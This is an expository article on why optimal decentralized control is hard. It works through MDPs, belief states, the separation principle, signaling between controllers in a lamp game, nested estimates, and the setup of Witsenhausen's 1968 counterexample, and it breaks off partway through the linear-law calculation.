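# Why Optimal Decentralized Control Is Intractable

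## Why a controller with a full view can ignore the past

Decentralized control is the part of control theory in which several decision-makers act on one system toward a shared goal, each with different information about it. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues give robotic soccer, the control of a power grid and several networking problems as examples in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. The field grew out of work by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner on static problems in organizations, and by Hans Witsenhausen on systems that change over time. Researchers also call these problems dynamic teams, to distinguish them from games, in which each player has a separate goal.

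*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2014) defines centralized control by two properties. A single controller makes every decision, and it has perfect recall, meaning it remembers everything it has observed and done. Under these conditions, dynamic programming yields the best rule for choosing actions. If the controller also sees the full current state of the system, it can follow the best rule without remembering the past.

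### The vocabulary

A control unit is meant to keep a well-insulated room at 20 degrees. Once an hour it reads the temperature and then heats or cools the room. The room is the *system* and the unit is the *controller*. The *state* of a system consists of the variables that, together with present and future actions and noise, determine how the system evolves. Here the state is a single number, the deviation x from 20 degrees. The *action* u is the number of degrees by which the unit warms the room, negative when it cools. The *noise* w is the effect of anything that nobody controls or foresees, such as an open door or an hour of sun. The *cost* measures discomfort and energy use, added up over the day.

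The *history* is everything the controller has observed and done so far, which here means every reading and adjustment since the morning. A *policy* is a rule that maps the controller's information to an action, and it may use the whole history. A *Markov policy* uses only the current state and the time.

The variables that make up the state depend on the physics. If the radiators stay warm for an hour after the heater shuts off, the air temperature alone doesn't determine what happens next, so the state must include the radiator temperature too. The state therefore captures every effect of the past on the system's future. Showing that the same variables are also enough to choose the best action requires a proof.

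Control theorists use a handful of standard models. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has one controller, which sees the state. The state evolves as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

and the system incurs a cost c(x(t), u(t)) at each of N decision times and a final cost F(x(N)) at the end. The controller minimizes the expected total. The noise terms must be independent of one another and of the initial state. If a draft in one hour made a draft in the next hour more likely, old readings would carry news about the future, and the modeler would have to enlarge the state to include it.

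In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the controller sees x(t) only through an observation y(t) = g(x(t), v(t)), where v(t) is measurement noise. Its policy maps all observations so far and all its earlier actions to the next action.

An *LQG problem* is a control problem with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. The state, action and observation are vectors of real numbers, with

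x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + v(t),

and the cost is the expected sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over time, plus a quadratic final cost. The matrices Q and R set the price of deviations and of effort.

A *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP) has finitely many states and several controllers. For two controllers, Bernstein and colleagues specify it by the following parts:

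- a finite set of states, one of them the initial state, and a finite set of actions for each controller;
- the probability P(s, a₁, a₂, s′) that the system moves from s to s′ when the controllers take actions a₁ and a₂;
- the reward R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) for that move, which both controllers share (a reward is a cost with the sign reversed);
- a finite set of observations for each controller, and the probability O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂) that the first receives o₁ while the second receives o₂;
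- a horizon T, the number of steps.

A local policy maps one controller's own sequence of observations to its next action, and a joint policy consists of one local policy for each controller. With a single controller, the model is a POMDP, or an MDP if the observation also reveals the state. Bernstein and colleagues call the model a Dec-MDP when the two controllers' observations together always determine the state, even if neither does alone. The controllers share one reward, so they have no conflict of interest. The new element is the *information structure*, which specifies who knows what and when.

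### Backward induction

In an MDP, the best Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state and time alone, does as well as the best policy of any kind. This leaves far fewer policies to consider. With two states, two actions and ten decisions, a Markov policy assigns an action to each of 20 pairs of state and time, so there are about a million Markov policies. A policy that uses history assigns an action to each of 699,050 possible histories, so there are 2 to the power 699,050 of those.

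The proof starts from the last decision and works backward. Write h(t) for the history at time t: all states up to and including x(t), and all actions before it. At time N−1 nothing can change the costs already incurred. If the state is x and the controller takes action u, the expected remaining cost is

q(x, u) = c(x, u) + E[F(f(x, u, w))].

The expectation runs over the noise w alone, and w is independent of everything that came before. So q depends on x and u and on nothing else in the history. Let μ(x) be an action that makes q(x, u) as small as possible. An arbitrary policy picks some action g(h) after a history h that ends in x, and by the choice of μ

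q(x, μ(x)) ≤ q(x, g(h)).

This holds for every history, and therefore on average, however the earlier actions were chosen, so replacing g by μ cannot raise the cost. Mahajan's *Structural results for MDP* bases a four-page proof on this inequality, adapting an argument that Witsenhausen published in 1979.

Now go back one step. Write V(N−1, x) for the smallest value of q(x, u), which is the expected cost still to come from state x if the last action is the best one. At time N−2 the expected remaining cost is c(x, u) + E[V(N−1, f(x, u, w))]. This has the same form as q, with V in place of the final cost, so the same argument produces a best action that depends on x alone. Repeating the step down to time 0 gives the recursion

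V(N, x) = F(x),
V(t, x) = minimum over u of { c(x, u) + E[V(t+1, f(x, u, w))] }.

This is the Bellman equation. Choosing the minimizing action at each time and state gives an optimal Markov policy. The two-state problem has a million Markov policies, but solving it this way takes 40 evaluations, one for each combination of time, state and action.

With infinitely many actions, a minimum may not exist. Yüksel (2026), in *Optimization and Control of Stochastic Systems*, covers that case with a theorem of David Blackwell, which states that for any rule that uses the state x and some further information y, there is a rule that uses x alone and has no higher cost. Given x, the cost of the original rule is an average over the actions chosen for different values of y, and at least one of those actions has a cost no higher than the average. The extra information can at best act as a source of randomness,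 which never gives a lower cost than the best single action.

Two steps of the backward induction rely on a single decision-maker with perfect recall.

1. *Folding the future into the present.* The proof averages later costs first given h(t+1) and then given h(t). Yüksel writes the whole cost as a nest of such averages, one inside the next. The nesting is valid because h(t+1) contains h(t), and that is perfect recall. If a later decision-maker lacked something an earlier one knew, the averages would no longer fit inside one another.
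2. *Choosing an action for each state separately.* The proof moves the minimization inside the expectation, which turns a search over rules into many small searches over actions. Someone must know x at the moment of choice and must choose the entire action. Two controllers who each see half the state and each set half the action cannot do this, because each must act the same way in all situations that look alike from where it stands.

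When several controllers all see the full state, each can compute μ(x) and carry out its own part. Forgetting the past does no harm because, by the theorem, memory would not improve their decisions. The two conditions become restrictive when controllers have only partial views. Mahajan and Mannan emphasize a related feature of the recursion: the future cost from a given state does not depend on past or current control laws. Without that independence, one could not settle the later decisions before knowing the earlier ones.

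The course notes *MDPs, Markov policies, dynamic programming, comparison principle, principle of irrelevant information* illustrate an optimal Markov policy with a machine-replacement problem. The machine's condition runs from 0 (new) to 5 (worst), and in each period it gets one step worse with probability 0.2. Condition s costs 2s per period. Replacing the machine costs a further 10 and returns the condition to 0. With five decisions in all, the recursion gives a policy of replacing the machine in condition 2 or worse at the first two decisions, replacing it in condition 3 or worse at the third, and keeping it at the last two, when too little time is left to recover the 10. The decision depends on the time and the machine's current condition, but not on how the machine reached that condition.

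### A regulator worked by hand

The recursion for the heated room needs only school algebra. Suppose for now that there is no noise and that the room holds its temperature unless the unit acts, so x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). There are two decisions, u(0) and u(1), and the cost is x² + u² at times 0 and 1, and x² at time 2.

At time 2 there is nothing left to decide, so V(2, x) = x², with coefficient 1. At time 1 the controller minimizes

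x² + u² + (x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2u + 2(x + u) = 0, hence u(1) = −0.5 x(1). Putting this back gives V(1, x) = x² + 0.25x² + 0.25x² = 1.5x². At time 0 the controller minimizes

x² + u² + 1.5(x + u)².

The derivative is zero when 2u + 3(x + u) = 0, so u(0) = −0.6 x(0) and V(0, x) = x² + 0.36x² + 0.24x² = 1.6x².

If the room starts 5 degrees too warm, the unit cools it by 3 degrees, then by 1, leaving it 1 degree too warm. The total cost is 25 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 40, which is 1.6 times 25. Removing the whole error at once would cost 50, and doing nothing would cost 75.

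The same pattern continues over longer horizons. Yüksel's general formula for scalar systems takes each coefficient P and gives the coefficient one hour earlier, 1 + P/(1 + P), along with the control law for that earlier hour, u = −P/(1 + P) · x. The coefficients run 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and approach the golden ratio, about 1.618, while the gain (the factor that multiplies x) approaches about −0.618. When many hours remain, the unit should therefore remove about 62 percent of any deviation each hour.

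Now add noise, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where w(t) has mean zero and variance σ². The only new quantity in the recursion is the expected square of the next state, and

E[P(x + u + w)²] = P(x + u)² + Pσ².

The last term does not contain u, so it raises the cost but does not affect the choice of action. The laws are still u(1) = −0.5 x(1) and u(0) = −0.6 x(0). Collecting the extra terms gives V(1, x) = 1.5x² + σ² and V(0, x) = 1.6x² + 2.5σ². If x(0) is 5 degrees and σ² = 1, the expected cost rises from 40 to 42.5.

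This is an example of certainty equivalence. Mahajan's *Linear Systems* credits Herbert Simon with the principle that, when the cost is quadratic, a decision-maker can replace an uncertain quantity with its mean and still choose the best action. The argument uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so the noise need not be Gaussian. It does rely on the quadratic cost. If temperatures above 25 degrees ruined a shipment of medicine in the room, the spread of the noise would affect the decision, and a cautious unit would aim lower on volatile days.

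Watching the state is still useful even though the gains are unchanged. A unit that committed at time 0 to cooling by 3 degrees and then by 1 would have an average cost of 40 + 3σ², against 40 + 2.5σ² for one that checks the state again before the second action. The gap is much larger in a simulated example from Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control*, with five state variables, two inputs and 30 steps. The optimal feedback policy had a cost of 224.2. A sequence of actions computed in advance from the initial state, as if there were no noise, had a cost of 423.7, hardly better than the 442.0 for doing nothing. A hypothetical controller that knew all the future noise would have had a cost of 137.6.

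### When the controller cannot see the state

Suppose next that the thermometer is unreliable. One reading no longer reveals the state, so old readings become useful. If the room has barely changed since morning, the average of three readings estimates the temperature better than the latest one alone. The controller now has to consider a history that grows every hour.

Dynamic programming survives because the history has a compact summary, the *belief state*: the probability distribution over the current state, given the controller's history. Write b(x) for the probability of state x. After the controller takes action u and receives observation y, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

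b′(x′) = P(y | x′) · Σₓ P(x′ | x, u) b(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all x′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum over x predicts where the action has moved the system. The factor P(y | x′) then gives more weight to states that make the reading likely.

The formula contains the action u, but not the policy that produced it. In Yüksel's derivation, the numerator and denominator at first both contain the probability that the policy would choose u given the history so far. The controller based u on its history and not on the hidden state, so this probability is the same for every x and cancels. Someone who took over at noon with a full log of readings and adjustments could therefore compute the right belief without knowing the previous operator's rule. If the log left out the adjustments, the newcomer would need that rule to reconstruct them.

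Beliefs behave like the states of an MDP because the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation. The cost of action u under belief b is the average of c(x, u) weighted by b(x). The theorem about Markov policies therefore applies to the belief process, and the controller can do as well using only its belief and the time as it could using the full history. According to *On Pioneering Works of Albert Shiryaev on Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Shiryaev formulated this reduction. Its drawback is that even a system with two states has a continuum of possible beliefs, one for each probability between 0 and 1.

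Sometimes a much smaller summary is enough. Mahajan and Mannan consider a device that sends packets over a channel that is either idle or busy. The channel stays in the same condition from one step to the next with probability 0.75, and the device observes that condition only by transmitting. Each transmission subtracts 0.4 from the reward, and a successful one adds 1. New packets arrive with probability 0.3 per step, and the device discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. However long its record of past attempts, the device needs only two facts about the channel: the condition it last observed and how many steps ago it observed it. After the device finds the channel busy, the probability that the channel is busy is 0.75 one step later, 0.625 after two steps and 0.5625 after three. The optimal device stays silent for two steps and transmits again on the third, which is also the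 first step at which the expected immediate return from transmitting is positive: 1 − 0.5625 − 0.4 = 0.0375.

Mahajan and Mannan use the term *information state* for any summary of the history that predicts its own next value and the current reward just as well as the full history does. The state of an MDP and the belief state of a POMDP are the standard examples.

### Separation of estimation and control

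In an LQG problem the belief is always Gaussian, so its mean and covariance describe it completely. The Kalman filter computes both. For the room with readings y = x + v, let S be the variance of x just before a reading and let V be the variance of the reading error v. The filter moves its estimate toward the reading by the fraction L = S/(S + V), which is close to 1 for an accurate thermometer and close to 0 for a poor one. The variance of x falls to (1 − L)S. Before the next reading, the filter adds the known action u to the estimate and the variance of w to the variance of x.

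The optimal controller then treats the estimate as the true state. If x̂(t) is the mean of x(t) given the history, the best laws for the room are u(0) = −0.6 x̂(0) and u(1) = −0.5 x̂(1), with the same gains as before. This is the *separation principle*. Stanford University's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* gives the proof and points out that the control gains do not depend on the noise and the filter gains do not depend on the costs. Two engineers could therefore design the filter and the controller independently.

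Suppose the initial deviation has mean zero and variance 1, and both kinds of noise also have variance 1. With a perfect thermometer the expected cost is 1.6 + 2.5 = 4.1. With the noisy one it is 4.85, so not knowing the state adds 0.75 to the expected cost. The variances S before the successive readings are 1, 1.5 and 1.6, the same numbers that came up as value coefficients. The estimation recursion runs forward in time and the control recursion runs backward, but Yüksel notes that the two are essentially identical.

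Separation holds because the controller's actions cannot affect how accurately it can estimate the state. The controller remembers its own actions, so it can subtract their effect from the state and from the readings. The remainder evolves as if nobody had controlled the system, and the error in estimating it is the same under every policy, including nonlinear ones. The expected cost is therefore the sum of a part that depends on the estimates and a part due to estimation errors, and the controller can influence only the first. Disturbing the room merely to learn about it thus has no benefit.

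In other problems, an action may affect the quality of later estimates, which control theorists call a dual effect. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) found a subtle error in an influential 1974 theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse on how this effect relates to certainty equivalence. Lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal derive separation from the linear model and the quadratic cost alone, and assume Gaussian noise only at the end, to make the estimate easy to compute. That estimate is the conditional mean, which is a linear function of the readings when the noise is Gaussian but may be a complicated nonlinear one otherwise. With Gaussian noise, the optimal action is therefore a linear function of everything the controller has observed.

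### Dividing the control

Now suppose the house has two rooms separated by a thin wall, each with its own thermometer and its own unit. Neither unit receives the other's readings. Heat flows between the rooms in proportion to the difference in temperature, the noise is Gaussian, and both units minimize the same quadratic cost. This is still the LQG problem, except that it has two controllers instead of one. A natural conjecture is that the optimal laws remain linear, with each unit acting on some weighted sum of its own readings.

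In 1968 Witsenhausen refuted the conjecture with a problem that has only two decisions. The argument for the conjecture is reasonable, but it shows only that two linear laws can each be the best reply to the other. If one unit uses a fixed linear law, all temperatures and readings remain jointly Gaussian. The other unit then faces an ordinary LQG problem, whose state includes the first unit's memory, so its best reply is also linear. Such a pair is called *person-by-person optimal*, meaning that neither controller can improve the joint policy by changing only its own law. But the two units might do better by changing their laws together, and the argument does not rule out a better pair that is nonlinear. Dynamic programming does not settle the question either, because, as Mahajan and Mannan point out, it does not carry over directly to several controllers with different information.

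## Why a controller with a local view needs its history

Each unit in the two-room house measures only the temperature of its own room. A single unit that measured both temperatures could discard its log, but a unit with only the local view should keep its log for three reasons: old readings carry information about the part of the state that the unit cannot measure, the other unit acts on its own log, and each unit's actions change what the other measures.

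### Three uses for the past

Suppose a room closes a tenth of the temperature gap to its neighbor every hour. An hour ago, room 1 was at 20 degrees and its unit did nothing. The room is now at 20.5 degrees. If the noise is negligible, room 2 must have been at 25 degrees an hour ago. Unit 1 could not have worked this out from the current reading alone.

A single controller with a poor thermometer benefits from old readings in the same way. In a team, controllers can need their history even in a Dec-MDP, because each one may not see the full state that their combined observations reveal, as Allen and Zilberstein point out in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*. Oliehoek explains in *Decentralized POMDPs* that the controllers' individual policies map histories to actions because the controllers do not observe a Markovian signal (one whose current value is enough to predict the next).

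Now let unit 2 see both rooms, while unit 1 still sees only its own room. Unit 2 sees the entire physical state, but unit 1 acts on its log, so unit 1 may act differently at noon on two days with the same noon temperatures but different mornings. Unit 2 therefore faces a larger system, made up of the house and unit 1's memory. The theorem about Markov policies applies to this larger system, so unit 2 would not need its history if it saw both the temperatures and unit 1's log. Because it does not see the log, it may need its own record of the morning to estimate what the log contains, even with a full view of the house.

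The remaining reason is *signaling*, which means choosing an action partly to inform another controller. For example, unit 2 might heat its room a little more than comfort requires so that the warmth seeping through the wall informs unit 1. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) explains that when an agent's actions depend on its private information, they reveal part of that information to agents who cannot see it directly. The paper also uses the term for unintended leaks, as when unit 2 cools an overheated room for comfort and unit 1 notices the draft. An agent in a game may prefer to hide what it knows, but members of a team have no such motive, since informing one another can raise the reward they share. To signal well, a controller needs to know what the receiver already knows, which depends on the past.

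### Two bits and a lamp

A small constructed example contains all three effects. A fair coin sets a bit X1 to 0 or 1, and two controllers, agent 1 and agent 2, both see it. The bit then flips with probability 0.1. The result is X2, which only agent 2 sees. Agent 2 may light a lamp, which reduces the team's reward by 0.2. Agent 1 sees whether the lamp is on and guesses X2, and a correct guess adds 1 to the reward. The agents agree on their rules in advance and have no other way to communicate.

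A central controller that saw X2 would leave the lamp off, name the bit and score 1. For the two agents, the best score takes some counting. Agent 2's rule assigns "on" or "off" to each of the four combinations of X1 and X2, so it has 16 possible rules. Agent 1's rule assigns a guess to each of the four combinations of X1 and the lamp, which also gives 16. That makes 256 joint policies. Since both agents know X1, they can settle their rules for X1 = 0 and X1 = 1 separately, and the two cases are mirror images. For a given X1, agent 2 has only four options:

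| Agent 2 lights the lamp | Agent 1's best reply | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| never | guess X1 | 0.9 |
| always | guess X1 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| if the bit flipped | guess X1 if the lamp is off, the opposite if it is on | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 |
| if the bit did not flip | guess X1 if the lamp is on, the opposite if it is off | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 |

The best pair of policies uses the lamp to signal that the bit flipped. Agent 1 is then always right, and the team is penalized for using the lamp one time in ten. This pair scores 0.98, and the other 255 joint policies all score lower.

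If agent 2 forgets X1, the lamp can depend only on X2. Never lighting it still gives a score of 0.9. Lighting it whenever X2 = 1 lets agent 1 learn the exact bit, but the lamp is then on half the time, so the score is again 0.9. If agent 1 forgets X1 instead, the lamp has to convey the whole bit, which lowers the average score by the same 0.1.

| Best expected score | Agent 1 remembers X1 | Agent 1 forgets X1 |
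|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 remembers X1 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| Agent 2 forgets X1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No lamp | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Agent 2 sees the whole current bit. Once X2 is determined, X1 has no further effect on the bit, the price of the lamp or the reward, so a single controller in agent 2's position could forget X1. Agent 2 needs X1 because agent 1 remembers it. In the right-hand column, where agent 1 has forgotten X1, agent 2 gains nothing by remembering it.

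Agent 2's memory of X1 improves the best score for any lamp cost c between 0 and 1 and any flip probability p between 0 and 1/2. The best score is 1 − cp if agent 2 remembers X1, and the larger of 1 − p and 1 − c/2 if it forgets. The difference is the smaller of p(1 − c) and c(1/2 − p), which is positive throughout these ranges. Memory helps because agent 2 then knows which message is rarer, so the agents can light the lamp only for that message, much as a compression code gives its longest codewords to the rarest symbols.

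An agent may also need to remember what its partner remembers even when there is no signaling. Suppose the lamp is removed and agent 2 names a bit at the same moment as agent 1 guesses X2. The team earns 1 if agent 1 guesses correctly and 1 more if both agents name the same bit. Agent 1 should guess the value of X1. If agent 2 remembers X1, it can match that guess every time, for an expected total of 1.9. If it knows only X2, it matches the guess 90 percent of the time and the total falls to 1.8. Neither agent's action affects what the other observes, so the loss arises entirely because agent 2 predicts agent 1's guess less accurately.

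The same situation arises in real-time coding, one of the cases in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018). An encoder observes a random sequence of symbols and sends one message per step to a decoder, which has to reproduce the sequence with a short delay. The encoder sees every symbol exactly and can discard all but the last few, but it must keep track of what the decoder can infer from the messages already sent.

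### The same observations, different beliefs

A single controller that cannot see the state can use its belief state in place of its history. Agent 1 cannot see X2, so the analogous approach would be to replace its history with a belief about X2. Suppose agent 1 saw X1 = 0 and now sees that the lamp is off. How likely is it that X2 is also 0?

The answer depends on agent 2's rule, even though agent 1 has seen the same things in all three of the following cases. If agent 2 never lights the lamp, the probability is 0.9. If it lights the lamp when the bit flips, the probability is 1. If it lights the lamp when the bit does *not* flip, the probability is 0.

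Bayes' rule shows where the dependence enters:

P(X2 = x | X1, lamp) = P(lamp | X1, x) · P(x | X1) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor P(x | X1) comes from the physics of the flipping bit. The factor P(lamp | X1, x) is agent 2's policy. For a single controller, the corresponding factor canceled. Agent 2, however, bases its action on X2, the very thing that agent 1 is trying to infer. The factor therefore varies with x and stays in the formula.

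Tavafoghi and colleagues call the single controller's advantage the policy-independence property of beliefs, and note that it generally fails with several agents. This failure is a problem for the designer, who has not yet chosen the rule. Once the team is running, agent 1 knows the agreed rule and can apply the formula.

Backward induction begins with the last decision, which is agent 1's guess. When X1 = 0 and the lamp is off, the best guess is 0 under two of the rules above and 1 under the third, so the designer cannot fix the guess before choosing agent 2's rule. The designer cannot begin with agent 2 either, because the value of lighting the lamp depends on how agent 1 will interpret it. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a circular dependence between strategies and beliefs. They discuss it for games, but it remains when the agents share a goal.

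Improving one rule at a time avoids the circularity, but it can get stuck at a suboptimal pair of rules. Suppose agent 2 never lights the lamp, and agent 1 ignores it and guesses X1. Lighting the lamp would only lower the score while agent 1 ignores it, and agent 1 can learn nothing from a lamp that is always off, so the pair is person-by-person optimal and stays at 0.9. A convention in which the lamp means "X2 is 1" is also person-by-person optimal and has the same score. So is the convention of lighting the lamp when the bit did not flip, which scores only 0.82. Agent 1 is always right under that convention, but agent 2 would mislead it by changing its rule alone. The designer can check all 256 joint policies here, but larger problems have too many history-based policies to check.

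### Estimates of estimates

In the lamp game, agent 2 knows exactly what agent 1 remembers, because both saw X1. If each had instead seen X1 through a separate, unreliable sensor, agent 2 would have to estimate what agent 1 had seen before deciding whether to light the lamp. To interpret the lamp, agent 1 would have to consider what agent 2 had probably thought about agent 1's reading. That would depend on what agent 2 expected agent 1 to infer, and so on with no obvious end.

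A linear problem turns this regress into numbers. Put two units in a single room, each with its own thermometer, and let neither see the other's readings. The initial deviation x(0) has mean zero and variance 1. An hour later the deviation is x(1) = x(0) + w, where w also has variance 1, and so does each reading error. All these quantities are Gaussian and independent. Each unit takes a reading y(0) and then a reading y(1), and only then do both units act, at the same moment. The cost is

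(x(1) + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

Write E₁ for unit 1's estimate of a quantity, given its two readings, and E₂ for unit 2's. Setting the derivative of the expected cost with respect to u₁ to zero gives

u₁ = −½ (E₁x(1) + E₁u₂),

and the condition for unit 2 has the same form. Unit 1 must therefore estimate the temperature and also unit 2's action. Substituting each condition into the other again and again gives

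u₁ = −½ E₁x(1) + ¼ E₁E₂x(1) − ⅛ E₁E₂E₁x(1) + …

The second term contains unit 1's estimate of unit 2's estimate of the temperature. The third adds another layer.

The Kalman filter gives the innermost estimate as 0.2 y(0) + 0.6 y(1). Unit 2 applies the same weights to its own readings, which are the true temperatures plus errors that unit 1 cannot predict. Unit 1's estimate of unit 2's estimate is therefore 0.2 E₁x(0) + 0.6 E₁x(1). Given both readings, unit 1's best estimate of the earlier temperature is E₁x(0) = 0.4 y(0) + 0.2 y(1), so its estimate of unit 2's estimate is 0.2 y(0) + 0.4 y(1). The next layer is 0.16 y(0) + 0.28 y(1).

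The newer reading has 3 times the weight of the older one in the first estimate, 2 times in the second and 1.75 times in the third. These estimates are therefore not all multiples of the Kalman estimate, so a unit cannot store that one number and compute every layer from it. Storing the first two estimates saves no space over storing the history, because together they determine both readings. With more readings, later layers can add new combinations of the readings.

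The series still has a simple sum here, u₁ = −(2y(0) + 7y(1))/31, which weights y(1) 3.5 times as heavily as y(0). Because no action affects a reading, a theorem of Radner's guarantees that this pair of laws is optimal. The expected cost is 0.9677. If each unit stored only its Kalman estimate and multiplied it by the best constant, the cost would be 0.9684. Pooling all four readings would reduce it to 0.909. In this example, then, the missing readings raise the cost much more than ignoring the nested estimates would, though the exact optimum depends on those estimates.

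Engineers can sometimes stop the regress. Tavafoghi and colleagues give the example of a local controller that sees the state and sends it over an unreliable channel to a remote controller. The local controller receives an acknowledgment each time a packet gets through, so it always knows what the remote controller has received. If acknowledgments could also get lost, the local controller would have to estimate what the remote controller knows, and the remote controller would have to estimate that estimate.

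Economists call the regress "forecasting the forecasts of others". Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, traces it to work by Townsend in 1983 and credits Sargent with showing that it resists finite-dimensional analysis even in linear Gaussian models. Babichenko handles it exactly in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the players have different goals. Each player estimates the random shocks themselves instead of estimating other players' estimates. In the room above, unit 1 would estimate x(0) and w and could compute every layer from those two estimates using fixed weights.

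This method removes the infinite hierarchy, but each player still needs memory to estimate the entire path of shocks so far, which keeps getting longer. Nested estimates also appear in the conditions for the best team policy, although Babichenko remarks that teams avoid the hierarchy because a planner with one objective solves a single-agent problem. A planner who chooses both laws does not have to find an equilibrium between rivals, but each unit in the room must still act on its own readings.

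Separate information raises costs more when the players' goals conflict. In Babichenko's two-player example, both players push a shared state and each observes it through a noisy private signal. Pooling the signals lowered costs by roughly 0.02 to 0.05 when the players wanted the state at the same value, and by 0.3 to 0.5 when they wanted it at opposite values. Most of the larger reduction came from ending the players' attempts to manipulate each other's beliefs.

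### Linear controllers with unbounded memory

The room example has only two readings, so it cannot show whether the required memory keeps growing. Whittle and Rudge (1974) addressed that question for a team of identical agents in *The optimal linear solution of a symmetric team control problem*. They derived the best linear control and found that its generating function is "in general irrational if there is more than one agent".

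A linear controller that has been running for a long time computes its action as a weighted sum of its readings, g₀y(t) + g₁y(t−1) + g₂y(t−2) + …. The generating function collects the weights in a single expression:

G(z) = g₀ + g₁z + g₂z² + …

If the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, then G(z) = 1/(1 − z/2). This function is rational, meaning it is a ratio of two polynomials. A controller can compute the sum by storing one number m and updating it with each reading by the rule m(t) = y(t) + ½m(t−1). For any other rational function, it also needs only a fixed number of such stored values.

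The function G(z) = 1/√(1 − z/2) is irrational. Its weights are 1, 1/4, 3/32, 5/128 and so on. They shrink faster than the first set, but no finite set of linear updates reproduces them exactly. (This function is an illustration and does not come from Whittle and Rudge's problem.) When the optimal weights have an irrational generating function, a controller with a fixed number of running estimates can't implement the best linear law. A single controller in an LQG problem doesn't have this problem, because its Kalman filter stores one estimate for each state variable.

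The result covers only linear control laws, and a nonlinear law might do better. It is also stated only "in general", and *Sufficient statistics for linear control strategies in decentralized systems* (Mahajan and Nayyar, 2014) lists several problems in which the best linear controllers need only finitely many estimates. An irrational generating function also does not show how much a controller loses by dropping very old readings, and the loss may be tiny when the weights fade quickly.

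In some problems, a fixed memory limit does worsen performance. *Dynamical orders of decentralized H∞ controllers* (Stoustrup and Niemann, 1999) studies H∞ control, which aims to limit the worst amplification of disturbances rather than an average cost. The paper shows that in some decentralized problems, controllers of bounded order (the number of values a controller stores) cannot come arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance. Even a controller with infinite memory does not always attain that performance exactly. The paper therefore proposes a heuristic method for designing near-optimal controllers of increasing order.

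### The missing summary

Dependence on history does not by itself make these problems intractable. The best policy for a POMDP also depends on the controller's whole history, but only through the belief state. The same reduction works for one member of a team if the designer fixes the other members' policies, because that member then faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes the physical state and the other members' memories.

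This belief is much less useful to the designer than a lone controller's belief. Tavafoghi and colleagues point out that it must cover the other agents' private information, which grows with every observation. The belief is also valid only for the policies the designer fixed. If the designer changes agent 2's lamp rule, agent 1's old beliefs are wrong. To work backward stage by stage, the designer would have to solve every stage for each way earlier policies might have correlated the agents' beliefs.

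Every controller must also be able to compute the summary. Mahajan and Mannan derive this requirement by considering a dynamic program for the whole team. To follow the program, each controller must know where the team currently is in it. But if the controllers acted only on shared knowledge, they would waste what each knows privately. In the lamp game, the shared knowledge is X1, so agent 2 would be ignoring X2. The program must therefore use shared knowledge to choose rules for acting on private knowledge, and searching for rules is still harder than searching for single actions.

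Mahajan and Nayyar study linear controllers that regularly share part of their histories. Each controller can replace its growing shared record with a fixed-size estimate, which it updates much as a Kalman filter does. Even with this summary, choosing the best weights for the controllers is still generally a non-convex problem, so a search that accepts only improvements can stop at a solution that is not the best.

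Some problems are hard even though the controllers have no history to summarize. In Witsenhausen's counterexample, each of the two controllers observes a single number and acts once.

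## Witsenhausen's two-stage counterexample

Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) introduced the counterexample, which can be illustrated with two controllers that each adjust the temperature of a heated room once, one after the other. Controller 1 has a perfect thermometer, but its energy costs money. Controller 2 has free energy but a noisy thermometer, and it has no access to controller 1's measurement or action. Their shared goal is to bring the room close to 20 degrees without spending too much on energy.

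### The problem

Let x0 be the initial deviation from 20 degrees. The two steps are

x1 = x0 + u1, where controller 1 sees x0 and chooses u1;
x2 = x1 − u2, where controller 2 sees only y = x1 + v and chooses u2.

The cost is k²E[u1²] + E[x2²]. The initial deviation x0 and the measurement noise v are independent zero-mean Gaussians. The second step subtracts u2, so u2 is the number of degrees that controller 2 removes. Its best action is therefore to remove its best estimate of x1, and x2 is the error of that estimate.

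Ho, who reviewed the problem 40 years after its publication, uses the case that has become the benchmark, in which k = 0.2, x0 has a standard deviation of 5 and v has a variance of 1. Since k² is 0.04, controller 1 adds as much to the team's penalty by moving the room 5 degrees as a final error of 1 degree does.

If controller 2 also knew x0, the cost would be zero, because controller 1 could do nothing and controller 2 could remove exactly x0 degrees without using its thermometer. The cost would also be zero if controller 2 had a perfect thermometer, or if controller 1's energy use did not count toward the cost. The problem is hard only because controller 1 knows x0 but adds to the cost by acting, while controller 2 can act without adding to the cost but does not know x0.

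Control theorists call this information structure *nonclassical* because controller 1's action affects what controller 2 observes, but controller 2 does not know what controller 1 knew. Başar points out in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* that the two controllers could also be a single controller that acts twice and forgets its first reading. Witsenhausen expected such structures wherever a controller has limited memory, and in large or mobile systems such as space missions, air traffic and high-speed ground transport. He also considered every communication problem nonclassical, since the sender and receiver never have the same data.

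### The best linear laws

Suppose controller 1 removes a fixed fraction a of the deviation, so u1 = −a x0. Then x1 = (1 − a)x0 is Gaussian with variance P = 25(1 − a)². The best estimate of x1 from y is P/(P + 1) · y, which is also linear, and its mean squared error is P/(P + 1). Since k² times 25 equals 1, the total cost is

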